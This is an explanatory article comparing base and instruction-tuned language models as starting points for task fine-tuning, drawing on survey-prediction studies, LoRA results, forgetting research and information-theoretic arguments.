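# Fine-tuning a base model or an instruction-tuned model on task data

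## What are the two routes from a pretrained model to a task model?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on examples of a particular kind of work. Developers who want a model for a single task usually download one and fine-tune it instead of training one from scratch. Many downloadable models come in two versions. The base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text. The instruction-tuned model, usually with "Instruct" or "Chat" in its name, is the same base model after more training in answering requests. Developers can fine-tune either version for their task, and it is not obvious which is the better starting point.

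Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models to predict how groups of Americans would answer a survey question before anyone runs the survey. They used about 70,000 examples, each pairing a group with its recorded answers. The plain-text prompt starts with a question about the respondent that is already answered (which part of the country do you live in? the South), then gives the survey question with its lettered options, and ends with the word "Answer". The model's probabilities for the letters are the predicted shares of the group choosing each option. One of the models they used, Meta's Llama 2, comes as a base model and as a chat model of the same size, so a team has to choose between them before training.

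### The stages of training

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, summed over the text. If the text continues "hardly any confidence", with each word counted as one token, and the model gives these words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8 − ln 0.9 = 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. If the model gave "hardly" a probability of 0.01 instead, the first term alone would be 4.6.

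Task fine-tuning keeps this loss and changes the data. Each example is now a prompt x with a desired output y, and the sum runs over the tokens of the output:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In the survey task there is no single right y, because the members of a group disagree. Suh and colleagues therefore train on the whole distribution of answers. They minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human shares and the model's probabilities, which equals the negative log-likelihood averaged over the group's answers, minus a constant. A model can do badly at this task even if it always gives the most popular answer the highest probability. If 60% of a group pick A and 40% pick B, a model that assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.98, while one that assigns 0.6 and 0.4 has the lowest possible loss, 0.67.

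Instruction tuning, if used, comes between pretraining and fine-tuning on the task. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes it as fine-tuning on a collection of language tasks written as instructions. The paper's own collection has 1,836 tasks. The loss is again the negative log-likelihood, now of a good answer given the request. Developers of chat models usually add a stage of preference or reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and has no reference text to imitate. A person, another model or an automatic check scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

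According to *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026), this training has grown from millions of tokens in the early years of instruction tuning to hundreds of billions now, comparable to the entire pretraining of GPT-3. A result about a chat model from 2023 may therefore not apply to a 2026 model with a similar label.

Instruction tuning also teaches the model a fixed format, the chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where the user's message begins and ends and where the reply should start. An instruction-tuned model was trained to answer mostly in this format, whereas a base model may have seen the tokens rarely or never. This complicates comparisons between the two, because the base model works better with plain survey text and the instruction-tuned model with the template, but if each gets its own format, the prompts no longer match.

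The two routes, then, are these:

- Direct: base model → task data
- Through instructions: base model → instruction data → task data

A developer with instruction data to hand can also mix:

- Mixed: base model → instruction data and task data together

On the route through instructions, the developer normally inherits the middle stage from the company that released the model, often without seeing the data. Mixing lets the developer control that stage but requires them to run it. The number of tasks in the mixture can also affect performance on each one. Longpre and colleagues kept eight tasks in every training run and varied how many others they added. Scores on the eight rose until the mixture held about 200 tasks and then slipped, though less in larger models. The decline probably occurred because the tasks competed for the same weights.

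### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to some of the weight matrices. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method to avoid storing a full copy of the model for each task. In the notation of *MAP* (2025), a later variant, a matrix W with n rows and m columns becomes W + AB, where A is n by r, B is r by m, and the rank r is much smaller than n and m. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

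One attention matrix in GPT-3 is 12,288 by 12,288 and has 151 million weights. At rank 8, which Suh and colleagues used for their much smaller survey models, A and B together have 2 × 8 × 12,288 = 196,608 trainable numbers, or one for every 768 weights in the matrix.

The method matters here because a small update may rely more on what the starting model already learned and do less damage to it. Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained models on programming instructions and measured how well they kept earlier abilities. The models scored 0.414 after full fine-tuning and 0.509 after LoRA at rank 64. In mathematics, with LoRA at rank 256, the scores were nearly the same (0.559 and 0.567).

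*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) traces much of this to the learning rate, the size of the steps that training takes. Biderman and colleagues had compared the methods at the one rate that was best for learning the new material. When lower rates were allowed, at least one fully fine-tuned version always beat LoRA at both learning and remembering. LoRA doesn't have to learn less, either. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* reports a finding from Thinking Machines Lab that a well-configured LoRA matches full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute. Results from comparing two starting models with one method at one learning rate therefore may not generalize well to other settings.

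### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

One can compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version either as released, by prompting both with the same questions, or after fine-tuning both on the same task data. Only the second comparison directly answers the developer's question, because a developer who plans to fine-tune won't use either model as released.

Comparing base and instruction-tuned models as released takes less compute than comparing them after fine-tuning, but it may not predict the fine-tuned result. Suh and colleagues chose base models because Moon and colleagues had found them better at predicting opinions when steered with prompts containing personal narratives. When Suh and colleagues fine-tuned both the base and chat versions of Llama 2, most of the large gap they had measured between the released models disappeared. Before fine-tuning, the chat model had put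 high probability on one particular answer letter, such as A, which is a serious fault in a survey predictor but weak evidence about what the weights still contain. Two models that score alike under prompting might also respond quite differently to training.

The choice of test also matters, because a difference between two starting models might show only on harder tests. Task data can most easily make up for a poor starting model on questions that resemble the data. An in-distribution test uses examples from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses examples from a relevantly different source. For the survey model, questions held back at random from the training surveys would be an in-distribution test. Suh and colleagues used harder tests, with topics and groups missing from the training data and with questions from the General Social Survey, which a different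 institution runs.

For instruction-tuned models, the boundary between new and familiar tests is also unclear, because a test that differs from the task data can still resemble the data used for instruction tuning. Hassid and colleagues describe a cycle in which a difficult benchmark appears and developers then gather post-training data that resembles it.

### Why the answer is not obvious

Instruction tuning can add substantial skills that a task may need, such as keeping to a requested format or working through a problem in steps. Hassid and colleagues trained models with random weights, and no pretraining, on modern post-training data for mathematics and code. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 51% on a competitive programming benchmark. Models that were pretrained first did 8 to 20 points better, but a developer who starts from the base model gives up whatever it would have learned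 from the post-training data. Longpre and colleagues directly compared Google's T5 with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-T5. Fine-tuning Flan-T5 gave better results than fine-tuning T5, and in fewer steps. Some of their target tasks were already in the instruction mixture, but they also saw the advantage on tasks outside it.

Instruction tuning changes the same weights that store what the model learned in pretraining, but its loss measures only performance on the instruction data. Suppose a weight helps the model estimate how many Republicans distrust scientists, and changing that weight makes the model's answers to requests slightly better. Training will change it, and nothing will push it back unless the developer adds a penalty for drift or mixes in some pretraining text. Longpre and colleagues note that tuning on human feedback has reduced models' performance on many conventional language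 tasks, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. They left human feedback out of Flan-T5, so their result is good evidence about supervised instruction tuning but weaker evidence about modern chat models.

### Intermediate tasks, 2018 to 2020

Researchers ran into this trade-off before instruction tuning became common. They took pretrained models such as Google's BERT, fine-tuned them on one large labelled dataset, and only then fine-tuned them on the task they cared about. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, used MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, as the intermediate task. It raised BERT's score on RTE, a small dataset testing the same skill, from 70.0 to 83.4. It lowered the score on CoLA, which tests judgements of grammar, from 62.1 to 59.8. (For small datasets like these the scores are the best of 20 restarts.)

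Another of their intermediate tasks was to spot sentences with swapped words. Training on this task lowered BERT's average score over nine tasks from 80.8 to 77.4, even though the sentences came from books that BERT had already seen in pretraining. The same training raised the average of OpenAI's first GPT model from 75.4 to 76.6. The harm evidently depended on the model as well as the intermediate task.

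Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018), in *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, tried a wider range of intermediate tasks on BERT. Three single tasks helped by less than a point each, though chance variation between runs was about half a point. The other single tasks hurt, and English–German translation lowered the average score from 78.8 to 73.9. Yet translation was among the best intermediate tasks for ELMo, an older model whose pretrained weights stayed almost entirely frozen. Wang and colleagues suspected that BERT was forgetting its pretraining, and the ELMo result fits that suspicion, though the two models differ in other ways.

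*Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues, 2020), the largest of these studies, paired 11 intermediate tasks with 10 target tasks on RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT. It found average changes from +2.6 points to −9.9. Training on duplicate-question detection, one of the three tasks that had helped BERT a little, lowered RoBERTa's scores by 7.1 points. Some of the drops came from runs that never rose above chance, which shows that training failed but doesn't prove that the model lost knowledge. There was better evidence of forgetting in the correlation between target scores and scores on small tests resembling the pretraining objective. For some of those tests, the correlation came almost entirely from cases where the intermediate task had done harm.

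A current instruction-tuned model has been trained on thousands of tasks instead of one, and that breadth may well protect it, as the Flan-T5 result suggests. But the early experiments give little reason to trust intuition about which training will help. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA both consist of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, yet as intermediate tasks for RoBERTa, Cosmos QA raised the average by 2.6 points and SocialIQA lowered it by 7.9.

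## What does it mean to lose information about a task?

RoBERTa's average fell by 7.9 points after training on SocialIQA, and it is natural to say that the model lost something. That could mean three different things, and a developer who plans to fine-tune should care which one happened:

- Erasure: the information is gone from the weights, and only new data can put it back.
- Lost access: the information is still in the weights, but prompts no longer bring it out.
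- Costlier recovery: fine-tuning can bring the information out, but it takes more examples than it would from the base model.

Suppose a base model learned from its pretraining text how much farmers trust scientists, and the survey data used for fine-tuning contain no farmers. If instruction tuning erased that information, the fine-tuned model's answers about farmers will be guesses. If instruction tuning only stopped survey-style prompts from drawing on that information, examples about other groups may well fix this for farmers too. If the fix takes 5,000 examples instead of 500, a team with 70,000 examples, as Suh and colleagues had, might never notice, but a team with 1,000 would.

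A low score is consistent with all three, so a single measurement can mislead. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented biographies until it recalled the facts in both, and then trained it only on new people. The new people's hometowns, employers and other details came from the same pool of answers as one of the old sets. Recall of the other old set collapsed, partly recovered, and then declined slowly. Since none of the old facts reappeared in training, the recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse. Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift of the model's internal representations of all those facts in the same direction, and the slow decline to separate changes in the representation of each fact. Lost access and erasure can therefore occur in a model at the same time.

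Even without such an experiment, models fail to recall much of what they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, such models could not recall 25–33%. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a model needed only one success in two tries for a fact to count as encoded, but four out of four for it to count as known. The figures also don't show whether post-training widened the gap, because there is no base version of GPT-5 to compare it with.

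### The data processing inequality

The worry about instruction tuning often rests on the idea that processing cannot create information, which information theory makes precise. The entropy H(T) measures the uncertainty about an unknown quantity T, in bits. The mutual information I(T; B) = H(T) − H(T | B) is how much learning B reduces this uncertainty on average.

Let T be the task-relevant facts, B the base weights, S the instruction data and M the instruction-tuned weights. T counts as random because the facts could have been otherwise, in which case the pretraining text, and so B, would have been different too. The argument, which adapts a proof in Tulsiani's lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory* (2025), has four steps:

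1. Training computes M from B and S, plus some random choices, such as the order of the examples, that have nothing to do with T. Someone who has B and S therefore learns nothing more about T from M: I(T; M | B, S) = 0.
2. It follows that M cannot contain more about T than B and S do together: I(T; M) ≤ I(T; B, S).
3. The chain rule splits the right-hand side in two: I(T; B, S) = I(T; B) + I(T; S | B). The last term is what the instruction data add for someone who already has the base weights.
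4. If S is independent of T and B, the last term is zero, which leaves I(T; M) ≤ I(T; B).

S has to be independent of T and B jointly. Suppose T is a single bit, S is a coin flip, and B records only whether the two differ. Neither S nor B alone gives any information about T, but together they determine it, like a key and an encrypted message. Training on S could then raise the information about T from zero to one bit.

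Real instruction data are rarely independent of the task, because they describe the same world. The model that Hassid and colleagues trained without pretraining could still write programs, so its post-training data must have contained a lot about programming. The bound that applies in practice is the longer one:

I(T; M) ≤ I(T; B) + I(T; S | B)

If the base weights hold 40 bits about the task and the instruction data could add 15, the instruction-tuned weights may hold anything from 0 to 55 bits. The inequality sets only the upper limit, so it doesn't determine how much information instruction tuning loses, or whether it loses any.

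Some changes lose no information. If training added the same fixed numbers to the weights of every possible base model, it might ruin all the answers, but anyone who knew the numbers could subtract them and get the base model back. An invertible change like this does not change the mutual information. A change can also discard information without losing any about the task. In Tulsiani's example, the number of heads in a series of tosses of a coin with unknown bias contains everything the tosses can reveal about the bias, although it discards their order.

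The inequality is also a poor guide to choosing a starting model. Pretraining is a form of processing too, so the raw pretraining text contains at least as much information about the task as the base weights do, yet nobody concludes that a developer should start from the text. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The games' rules and the training algorithm are short, so by the classical measures its large network contains almost no information, yet it plays at a superhuman level. They attribute this mismatch to the classical theory's assumption that whoever uses the information has unlimited computing power.

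### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop that assumption. They choose a family V of predictors that the user can actually run, and ask how much X helps the best of them to predict Y:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f(Y | X) over all predictors f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

This quantity equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, but when V is smaller, processing the input can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted coded messages. By Shannon's measure, the encrypted text contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code can use almost none of it. Decryption makes nearly all of that information usable.

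Usable information can rise even while the total falls. Let X be two fair coin flips and let Y record whether they differ. X determines Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear classifier, which only adds up weighted inputs, can do no better than guess, so the usable information for linear classifiers is 0. If X is instead a single bit that equals Y 90% of the time, the mutual information drops to 0.53 bits, but a linear classifier can use all of it.

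An instruction-tuned model could be like that single bit, in that it is easier to fine-tune than its base model but contains less information about the task. We would then expect it to reach better scores in fewer steps, as Flan-T5 did, but we would expect the same result if the instruction data had added information.

How much information is usable depends on the method. For a developer who only writes prompts, V contains whatever the model will do in response to some prompt. A linear classifier trained on the model's hidden layers (the lists of numbers it computes between input and output) gives a different family, and so does a rank-8 LoRA. Full fine-tuning is a special case because the base model and its instruction-tuned version normally have the same architecture, so with unlimited data and training steps either could in principle reach any weights the other could. The starting model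 matters because data and steps are limited. For someone who intends to fine-tune, the most important kind of loss is therefore usually the kind that takes more data or steps to recover from.

### An example with answer probabilities

Sharpening, the concentration of a model's probability on fewer answers, shows how much the kind of loss matters. Say a group's answers to a survey question split 50%, 30% and 20%, and the base model predicts exactly that. Suppose instruction tuning has the effect of raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling so that they add up to 1:

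(0.5, 0.3, 0.2) → (0.0625, 0.0081, 0.0016) → (0.87, 0.11, 0.02)

The model now predicts the survey much less well, with its average loss on this question rising from 1.03 to 1.49. But taking fourth roots and rescaling recovers (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) exactly, and even the rounded figures (0.87, 0.11, 0.02) give (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). If the same power applies to every question, fine-tuning has only one number to learn, and a handful of examples might be enough. No single correction will work if the power varies between questions in a way that can't be inferred from the model.

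Now suppose the instruction-tuned model gives (1, 0, 0). An original split of (0.9, 0.06, 0.04) would have given the same output, so nobody can recover the original split from the output. The information has been erased from the output, but the hidden layers may still differ between the two cases, and fine-tuning can use them. Real models probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and finding out where requires measuring their probabilities.

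### How to test for each kind of loss

A test that recovers the information proves that it survived. If several tests fail to recover it, erasure is more likely but not proven, because a better prompt or probe might still succeed.

The easiest way to check for lost access is to change the prompt. In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) removed the question and gave models a list such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", to see whether they would continue with the right birth year. With enough examples in the list, this extracted 61% of the facts on average from four open models, against 45% for prompts written by people. Much of the gain came from making the answer format clear. When Wu and colleagues compared the probabilities of 100 possible answers instead of reading the model's free text, the lists still did better, but only by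 78% to 71%. They also found that instruction tuning lowered the number of facts they could extract. This is a reason for concern, but the method may favour base models, because a list of names and dates looks more like pretraining text than a chat.

Researchers can use probes to look for the information in a model's hidden layers instead of its output. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict the answer from what a hidden layer computes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how often a probe ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, and compared this with rankings based on the model's own output probabilities. The probes did better on all three models tested, by 40% on average, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model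 had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. All three models were instruction-tuned, so finding out whether instruction tuning had hidden the answers would require running the same probes on the base versions.

A probe's score means little alone, because the probe may be using something obvious. In the survey task, a probe could score well just by reading the respondent's party from the prompt. *Conditional probing*, a 2021 paper, trains one probe on the obvious information and another on the same information plus the hidden layer, then takes the difference between their scores. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) divides that difference by the largest improvement possible. If party alone explains 50% of the variation in answers, the full prompt could explain 70%, and party plus the hidden layer explains 60%, then the hidden layer provides half of the possible improvement. A low score from a linear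 probe is still weak evidence of erasure, since a layer can hold a lot of information in nonlinear form, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out.

Brief retraining comes closer to what a developer will do. If a short run on a few examples brings back far more than the examples contain, the rest must have been in the weights. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai et al., 2025) uses the term "spurious forgetting" for drops in performance where the model has kept the knowledge but lost its alignment with the task. *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (Zhang, Cao et al.) applies such a test to instruction tuning, retraining on text like that used in pretraining. If the retraining data contains the answers to the test questions, the experiment will measure new learning instead of recovery.

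A learning curve can show whether a starting model needs more data to recover the information. It plots test loss against the number of fine-tuning examples, say 100, 1,000 and 10,000, for each starting model. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, explain why comparing at a single dataset size is not enough. Suppose that, in the coin example, Y records whether the number of heads among a secret selection of 50 coins is odd. One learner sees all the coins, including many outside the selection. Another sees only a copy of Y that is wrong 10% of the time. The learner with the noisy copy is right 90% of the time from the start and never improves. The learner with the coins is close to guessing at first, but once it has somewhat more examples than there are coins, it can work out the selection and is always right.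 The noisy copy would therefore do better in a comparison on 10 examples, and the coins would do better on 10,000. Whitney and colleagues suggest fixing a target loss and counting the examples each option needs to reach it, which also shows how many extra examples the slower one needs.

The shape of the curve may help distinguish erasure from lost access. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) add up the loss on each training example just before the model trains on it, then subtract the loss the finished model would have on the same number of new examples. If four examples have losses of 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, and the finished model's average test loss is 0.4, the result is 4.0 − 1.6 = 2.4. This estimates how much information the model had to take from the data. They argue that the amount per example falls steadily as the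 dataset grows if fine-tuning draws out an ability the model already has, but can rise before falling if fine-tuning teaches a new one. They derive this from deliberately simple models and report consistent results from experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

If a base model showed the first pattern on a task and its instruction-tuned version showed the second, that would be good evidence of erasure. However, a model that doesn't know the answer format will learn it within the first few examples, which bends the early part of the curve for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Base and instruction-tuned models often differ in how well they know the format, so Donoway and colleagues' advice to score only the tokens of the answer itself is especially important here. Both models should also be trained with the same method.

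If the two curves meet at 10,000 examples, the instruction-tuned model may have recovered what it knew, or it may have learned it again from the task data. The difference doesn't matter to the developer for groups that the task data cover. The test set can distinguish between these explanations only if it includes questions about groups that the task data leave out, such as the farmers.

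## Which starting model does better after the same task fine-tuning?

In most published comparisons, the instruction-tuned model does slightly better than its base model after fine-tuning, and in several it also learns faster. The main exception is the survey experiment by Suh and colleagues, in which the base model did better, narrowly on one test and by a wider margin on questions from a different survey. Few of these comparisons isolate the effect of the starting model, and some of the differences between the two models are smaller than the effect of a badly chosen learning rate or prompt.

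### What a fair comparison needs

Both models should train on the same examples, and each should get a prompt format that suits it, because the format alone can determine which model scores higher. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) tested released models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but included no solved examples, the base models did better, by as much as 32.67% for Llama 3 70B. The instruction-tuned models matched or beat them only when the prompt included solved examples. Fine-tuning should weaken this effect, since either model will learn the format from thousands of examples, but 200 may not be enough. The safest design is to train each model both in plain text and in the chat template, then compare their best results.

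The learning rate also needs to be tuned separately for each starting model. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, gave models three pairs of small number grids and asked for a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The programs are written in a language of 119 functions, and the main test tasks require combining functions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 2.2% of these tasks within 16 attempts when trained at a learning rate of 0.00005, which had worked well for Qwen3-8B, and 9.8% when trained at 0.00002.

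The best learning rate depends on the training method too. At a rate of 0.00005, Qwen3-8B solved 20.4% of the tasks within 64 attempts after full fine-tuning but only 4.8% after LoRA. At 0.0002, two LoRA runs reached 17.4% and 17.8%. Researchers who find the best rate for one starting model and reuse it for the other may unknowingly give the first a large advantage.

They also need to repeat the training with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Over seven runs that differed only in the seed, Ma and Anand's Qwen model averaged 16.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. If two equally good starting models both varied this much, the difference between a single run of each would have a standard deviation of √2 × 5.8 = 8.2 points, so a five-point lead would be weak evidence that one model was better.

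A comparison should also cover several training set sizes and include tests that differ greatly from the training data. No experiment described below is known to meet all of these conditions.

### The SubPOP experiment

Suh and colleagues' dataset, SubPOP, has roughly 70,000 training examples, which combine 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel with 22 groups, such as Southerners, Republicans and people who did not finish high school. They applied rank-8 LoRA to two of the matrices in each attention layer. Their loss was the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is largest when the model assigns a low probability to an answer that many people give.

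For testing they used the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account. It measures how much probability someone would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn the prediction into the real distribution. If F_H(i) is the share of the group that chose one of the first i answers, and F_M(i) is the model's probability for those answers, the distance is

W = Σᵢ |F_H(i) − F_M(i)|

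Suppose 50% of a group have a great deal of confidence in the military, 30% have only some and 20% have hardly any. One model predicts 30%, 50% and 20%, which puts 0.2 of the probability one step away from where it belongs, so W = 0.2. Another predicts 30%, 30% and 40%, which puts the same amount two steps away, so W = 0.4. A test that checked only the most popular answer would fail both models equally, because both get that answer wrong.

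Suh and colleagues also tried the Wasserstein distance as the training loss. The distance on held-out questions was about the same, so training on one measure and testing on another probably made little difference.

They ran two tests. OpinionQA has about 500 questions from other waves of the same Pew panel, including topics missing from the training data. SubPOP-Eval has 133 questions from the General Social Survey. The table gives the average distance for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, where lower is better:

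| | OpinionQA | SubPOP-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Base, before fine-tuning | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Chat, before fine-tuning | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Base, after fine-tuning | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Chat, after fine-tuning | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| New sample of the same people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row comes from randomly resampling the original respondents. It shows how much two samples of the same group would differ by chance, so a model can hardly be expected to do better.

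The chat model did worse than the base model before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning closed most of the gap. On OpinionQA, the gap shrank from 0.135 to 0.003, a reduction of 98%. On SubPOP-Eval, the unfamiliar survey, it shrank from 0.177 to 0.027, a reduction of 85%.

These percentages overstate how well the chat model does, because its starting scores were so bad. Before fine-tuning, it put high probability on one answer letter whatever the question, so it did much worse than a predictor that gives every answer an equal share. Much of its improvement came from correcting this. A more useful scale runs from the equal-shares predictor's score to that of the new sample of people. On OpinionQA, the fine-tuned base model covers 49% of that range and the fine-tuned chat model 47%. On SubPOP-Eval, they cover 50% and 34%, respectively.

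The remaining gap is also large compared with the gain from more training data. When Suh and colleagues trained base models on a quarter of the data, the models achieved 72–78% of the improvement on OpinionQA that they got from the full dataset. For Llama 2 7B, using all the data instead of a quarter therefore improved the result by less than 0.02. The chat model's deficit on SubPOP-Eval is larger, at 0.027, although the two figures come from different tests.

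This is one result from one pair of models released in 2023, with a single score for each. Suh and colleagues report a search over learning rates and batch sizes for base models but none for the chat model. They used plain question-and-answer prompts, which probably suit the base model better. Either choice could explain some of the gap, but it isn't obvious why either would hurt the chat model on one survey and hardly at all on the other.

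They also tested groups missing from the training data, but report these results only for the base model. Fine-tuning closed 43% of the distance to the human sample for missing groups, compared with 47% for groups in the training data. The same figures for the chat model would show whether it retained its knowledge of missing groups as well as the base model did.

### A survey experiment with the opposite result

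Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, worked on nearly the same task, with countries instead of American groups. They fine-tuned both the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B on 6,841 examples, drawn from 150 World Values Survey questions in 46 countries. They also used Kullback–Leibler loss and LoRA at rank 8.

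Their main score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a perfect prediction scores 1. Before fine-tuning, the base model averaged 0.765 and the Instruct model 0.613. These are the scores afterwards:

| Test | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| New questions, training countries | 0.770 | 0.777 |
| Training questions, African countries | 0.858 | 0.881 |
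| New questions, African countries | 0.773 | 0.783 |
| Training questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.877 | 0.890 |
| New questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.781 | 0.784 |
| Average | 0.812 | 0.823 |

With fine-tuning, the Instruct model went from far behind the base model to slightly ahead on every test. It also finished ahead on all five by Wasserstein distance, averaging 0.067 against the base model's 0.075.

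The Instruct model's lead was smaller on new questions (0.003 to 0.010) than on training questions in new countries (0.013 to 0.023). This weakly supports the idea that an instruction-tuned start does relatively worse further from the training data. Cao and colleagues also ran a test on a different survey, but they report results for the Instruct model and an older chat model, Vicuna, and not for the base model. We therefore can't tell from their study whether the gap that Suh and colleagues found on the General Social Survey would appear here too.

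A control experiment by Cao and colleagues suggests that the Instruct model did better because it made better use of the country named in the prompt. When they replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one, the fine-tuned models scored almost the same, 0.787 for base and 0.786 for Instruct. This suggests they were about equally good at predicting how people answer in general. With the correct country, the base model scored 0.025 higher and the Instruct model 0.037 higher. The Instruct model's practice in following requests may have helped, since the prompts asked how someone from a particular country would answer.

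Some of the gap before fine-tuning came from how the models' answers were obtained. The scores of 0.765 for the base model and 0.613 for the Instruct model use the probabilities of the answer letters. When Cao and colleagues instead prompted the models to write out the percentages, the base model fell to 0.709 and the Instruct model rose to 0.738. With the higher-scoring method for each model, the gap shrinks from 0.152 to 0.027 without any training.

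The comparison after fine-tuning also has weaknesses. Cao and colleagues give one learning rate for both models and report no search for a better one. When they shuffled the answer options in the test questions, the Instruct model's average fell from 0.823 to 0.782, a drop nearly four times its lead over the base model. They report this test only for the Instruct model, so some of its lead could come from learning which positions in the list of options are popular.

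### Can a developer choose by testing the released models?

*Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (2025) recommends choosing the starting model by its score before fine-tuning. The advice comes from an experiment with models from three families. On TATQA, a test about tables, Mistral scored 18.0 before fine-tuning, OLMo 14.3 and Phi 13.0, and the best fine-tuned model was also a Mistral model.

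The model that scores best before fine-tuning does not always score best after it. Of the seven models Cao and colleagues fine-tuned, Llama 3 base had the best score beforehand and came fifth afterwards, while Llama 3 Instruct went from worst to second. Scores ranged from 0.613 to 0.765 before fine-tuning, but only from 0.801 to 0.826 after it. Choosing the model with the higher initial score may work when the models had different pretraining, because a higher score can reflect more knowledge. It is less reliable for choosing between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, because a low score can come from a tendency that fine-tuning easily corrects.

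Large gaps between released code models deserve the same caution. In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested the base and Instruct versions of DeepSeek-Coder 33B on filling in missing code. On one benchmark, the base model scored 64% and the Instruct model 11%. They did not fine-tune both versions for that task, so the results don't show how much of the gap would remain if they had.

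### Evidence from other tasks

Longpre and colleagues compared T5 and Flan-T5 on more tasks than either survey study covers, and Flan-T5 did better. They plotted accuracy during training on five tasks outside the instruction mixture. Flan-T5's accuracy rose faster on all five and reached higher peaks, so training T5 for longer would not have made it as accurate. On some tasks with little data, Flan-T5 beat the fine-tuned T5 even without task fine-tuning.

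Gupta, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners*, measured how much task data an instruction-tuned start saves. They used Tk-Instruct, a version of T5 with 3 billion parameters and instruction tuning on 757 tasks. They then took 119 other tasks from the same collection and trained a separate model for each. The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an output matches the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100:

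| Maximum examples per task | Share of all task data | T5 | Tk-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | – | 65.93 |
| 200 | 6% | – | 68.34 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 68.91 | 71.71 |
| No limit | 100% | 70.99 | 72.04 |

Tk-Instruct came close to T5's 1,000-example performance with only 200 examples per task, and with 1,000 it beat T5 trained on all the data. When Gupta and colleagues trained one model on all 119 tasks together, Tk-Instruct scored 70.40 with 6% of the data, while T5 scored 68.10 with 25%.

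However, the two models received different prompts. Tk-Instruct's prompts included a definition of the task and two solved examples with every input, which made them about four times as long on average as T5's, which contained only the input. Gupta and colleagues also gave T5 preliminary training on the 757 tasks without instructions, then trained it on 200 examples of each new task. It scored 64.29, about four points below Tk-Instruct with the same amount of data. They credit the difference to instructions in the preliminary stage, but this T5 had no instructions in the final stage either. The experiment shows that instructions helped in at least one stage, but it can't separate the effect of a better starting model from that of a more informative prompt.

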